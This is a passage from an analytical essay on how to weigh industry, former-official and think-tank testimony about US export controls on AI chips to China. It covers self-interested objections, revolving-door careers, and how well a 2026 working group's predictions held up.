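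On the affiliates rule, by contrast, a former official's opinion is more informative than another company's would be. Estevez said he had considered a similar rule and decided against it. Working out who owned what had been "tough for us, even", although BIS had far more resources than most exporters. He preferred that BIS investigate companies and name them on the Entity List, so that exporters had a clear list to follow.

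Estevez supported strict controls on China and, unlike the exporters, had no sales to protect, so his account gives some independent support to the industry's complaint about ownership checks. He gave this account after the government had suspended the rule, but he had made the decision while in office.

### What is an objection against interest worth?

Goldman's method also shows why self-interested complaints carry so little information. Suppose a chip maker would call a costly new rule unworkable 95 percent of the time if it really were unworkable, and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Its complaint makes a flaw only slightly more likely:

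0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Suppose a former official would criticize a rule from their own time in office 30 percent of the time if it were flawed, but only 3 percent of the time if it were sound:

0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10

The percentages are invented, but they show why a statement that costs the speaker something deserves more weight.

Estevez mildly criticized the diffusion rule, which BIS had issued while he was in charge, telling The Wire China that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors" in it. He defended the rule's overall approach and did not name the factors, so we can't tell from this remark which of the industry's objections he shared.

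Borman's case is less clear. He now works for the law firm Akin, yet he considers the chip controls partly successful. Clients who want the controls removed would not welcome that view. But strict controls also bring work to law firms, so his statement goes against some clients' interests more than the firm's.

Huang's admission that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China was bad for Nvidia, so it is good evidence that smuggling happens. But prosecutors had already described several schemes in detail, and two defendants had pleaded guilty. The same admission in early 2025 would have been much more useful to BIS.

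Companies' objections to the diffusion rule mostly followed their positions in the market. Patel and colleagues expected the rule to hurt data center companies with large projects in countries such as Malaysia, India and Brazil. Oracle, which had such plans, protested the most. Microsoft is a partial exception, because it campaigned against caps that would have hurt smaller competitors more.

Oracle's objections can still be right even though it has a financial interest. A company with billions of dollars at stake in Malaysia has a strong reason to work out exactly what a 7 percent limit would do there, and may do so before anyone else. Collins and Evans suggest that outsiders ask whether a claim is so self-serving as to cause concern, and whether the person has made unreliable claims before. Glueck's forecasts of enormous market losses do badly on both questions. Glueck also points out that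 few commercial data centers had any reason to meet a standard written for US government data. Readers can assess that point without trusting Glueck, because they can check what the standard is for.

### Careers between government and industry

Several of the best-informed critics, including Borman, Kevin Wolf and Nazak Nikakhtar, have moved from BIS to law firms. An official who hopes for such a job may be reluctant to offend future clients. Once at a firm, they may come to see a rule as those clients do, or may keep defending a rule they helped write.

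Readers can look for positions that do not simply serve clients, such as Wolf and Borman's call for more specialists at BIS. McGuire now works at a think tank and doesn't need to please exporters, but he presumably wants the controls he helped design to succeed.

These career moves also take expertise away from the bureau. Industry pays more, so BIS recruits people by appealing to its mission and promising "a lot more responsibility a lot sooner", Borman said, according to Export Compliance Daily. But someone who handles important licenses early in their career soon becomes valuable to the companies that apply for them. A longer ban on working for industry after leaving BIS would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might make the bureau's jobs harder to fill.

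Serving enforcement agents see suspicious cases first but can rarely discuss them in public. The allegations that in 2025 Commerce officials had blocked investigations into Nvidia chips came out only in late 2026, through unnamed sources whose interests and track records readers cannot check. A table of public statements will therefore probably understate what agents knew.

### Hindsight and the people who wrote the rules

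Picking out warnings that came true can make almost any group look wise. Collins and Evans discuss the objection that people can identify the real experts only after a dispute is over, but governments have to decide sooner. The failed forecasts about Malaysia and the size of Oracle's market help offset this selection of successes, though they were also selected.

A fairer test is to take one document from before the events and check everything it predicted. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, summarized the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in February 2026. They made several predictions specific enough to check:

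- They cited an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. BIS approved more than 879,000 H200-class chips.
- They warned that front companies could hide the real users in China. Nvidia's applications later turned out to mention two companies that a congressional committee chairman called fake.
- They expected Beijing to limit imports even after Washington approved them. One industry analyst gave the same explanation for low sales in November.
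- They thought the government could control overseas cloud access by attaching conditions to chip exports, but that data centers in the United States posed a harder legal problem. BIS took the export route in November and left American data centers out.

This is a good record, although the allegations about the front companies remain unproven. Tang and Tran also suggested that H200 sales might reduce Chinese demand for rented American computing power, which nobody can yet confirm. The memo is hard to place in either group because the institute brings together policymakers, technologists and industry leaders. If the working group included practitioners, its success may have come from combining their knowledge with researchers'.

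The group also noticed a problem that affects the November rule. Several members said that if a customer can split a job among ten clusters, the government may have to set its monitoring threshold ten times lower. This would catch more evasion, but cloud companies would have to collect and compare more information about researchers, start-ups and other lawful users. Cloud companies had raised privacy objections to customer checks in 2024, but they also had costs to avoid. The same concern is more persuasive coming from people who were looking for ways to make the controls work.

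Rule writers had relevant experience as well. Estevez told The Wire China that his team worked through a checklist before issuing a major control: what it was meant to achieve, whether it was likely to succeed, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies, and how the adversary might retaliate. Critics who warned about lost sales or Chinese retaliation were therefore raising matters that officials had considered. Experienced people disagreed on such questions, so a reader has to weigh their arguments.

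The drafters were weaker on details that only an exporter would run into. Nothing on Estevez's checklist would reveal that "ultimate consignee" had two meanings, or that a factory could receive chips to finish them but not to repair them. Someone who fills in shipping papers or runs a repair line would probably have noticed both within days of seeing a draft. This is a good reason to let companies comment before a rule takes effect, even if officials then ignore most of what they say about lost revenue.

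### Can the rule work, and is its aim right?

Practical experience gives critics the most authority on whether a rule is workable. A packager knows when it can count the dies in a chip, and a compliance officer knows how long an ownership search takes. Neither has special knowledge of whether the United States should try to hold back Chinese AI, which depends on military risks, relations with China and how much harm to ordinary Chinese users is acceptable. Former officials may have seen intelligence on the risks, but how to weigh them is still a political decision.

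Some disputes that appear to be about enforcement are partly about the aim of the controls. CNAS pointed out in its 2024 submission that training a leading general-purpose AI model took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, while specialized models for tasks such as image recognition needed only tens to hundreds. Smuggling 200 chips would therefore do little to help a Chinese company catch up with the best American models, but it could be enough for a military system that identifies targets.

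This helps explain why Estevez called smuggling "a little drip" while prosecutors were describing it as a serious threat. He was asking whether smugglers could supply as many chips as China needed, and he considered remote access the greater risk. His answer fits the aim of preserving a national lead better than that of denying chips to China's military, which he also gave as a reason for the controls. Borman recognized the same difficulty when he said that if smaller AI systems also threaten national security, the government may have to control more chips, and then it must ask whether American companies can sell enough of them outside China.

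The claim that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology is a forecast about both customers and the Chinese government. Nvidia knows what its customers want but doesn't know which purchases Beijing will allow. Tang and Tran cited reports that Beijing had made some companies buy a minimum quantity of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones, and they saw no sign that H200 sales were weakening Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. A specialist in Chinese industrial policy may be able to forecast this better than a chip company's sales staff.

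Tang and Tran also concluded that the US government had not decided whether it wanted to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or influence the conditions under which it develops. CNAS had asked BIS for an explicit strategy two years earlier. Without one, an exporter can show that a license took 76 days and an agent can show that a server disappeared, but neither can say how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a given amount of smuggling.
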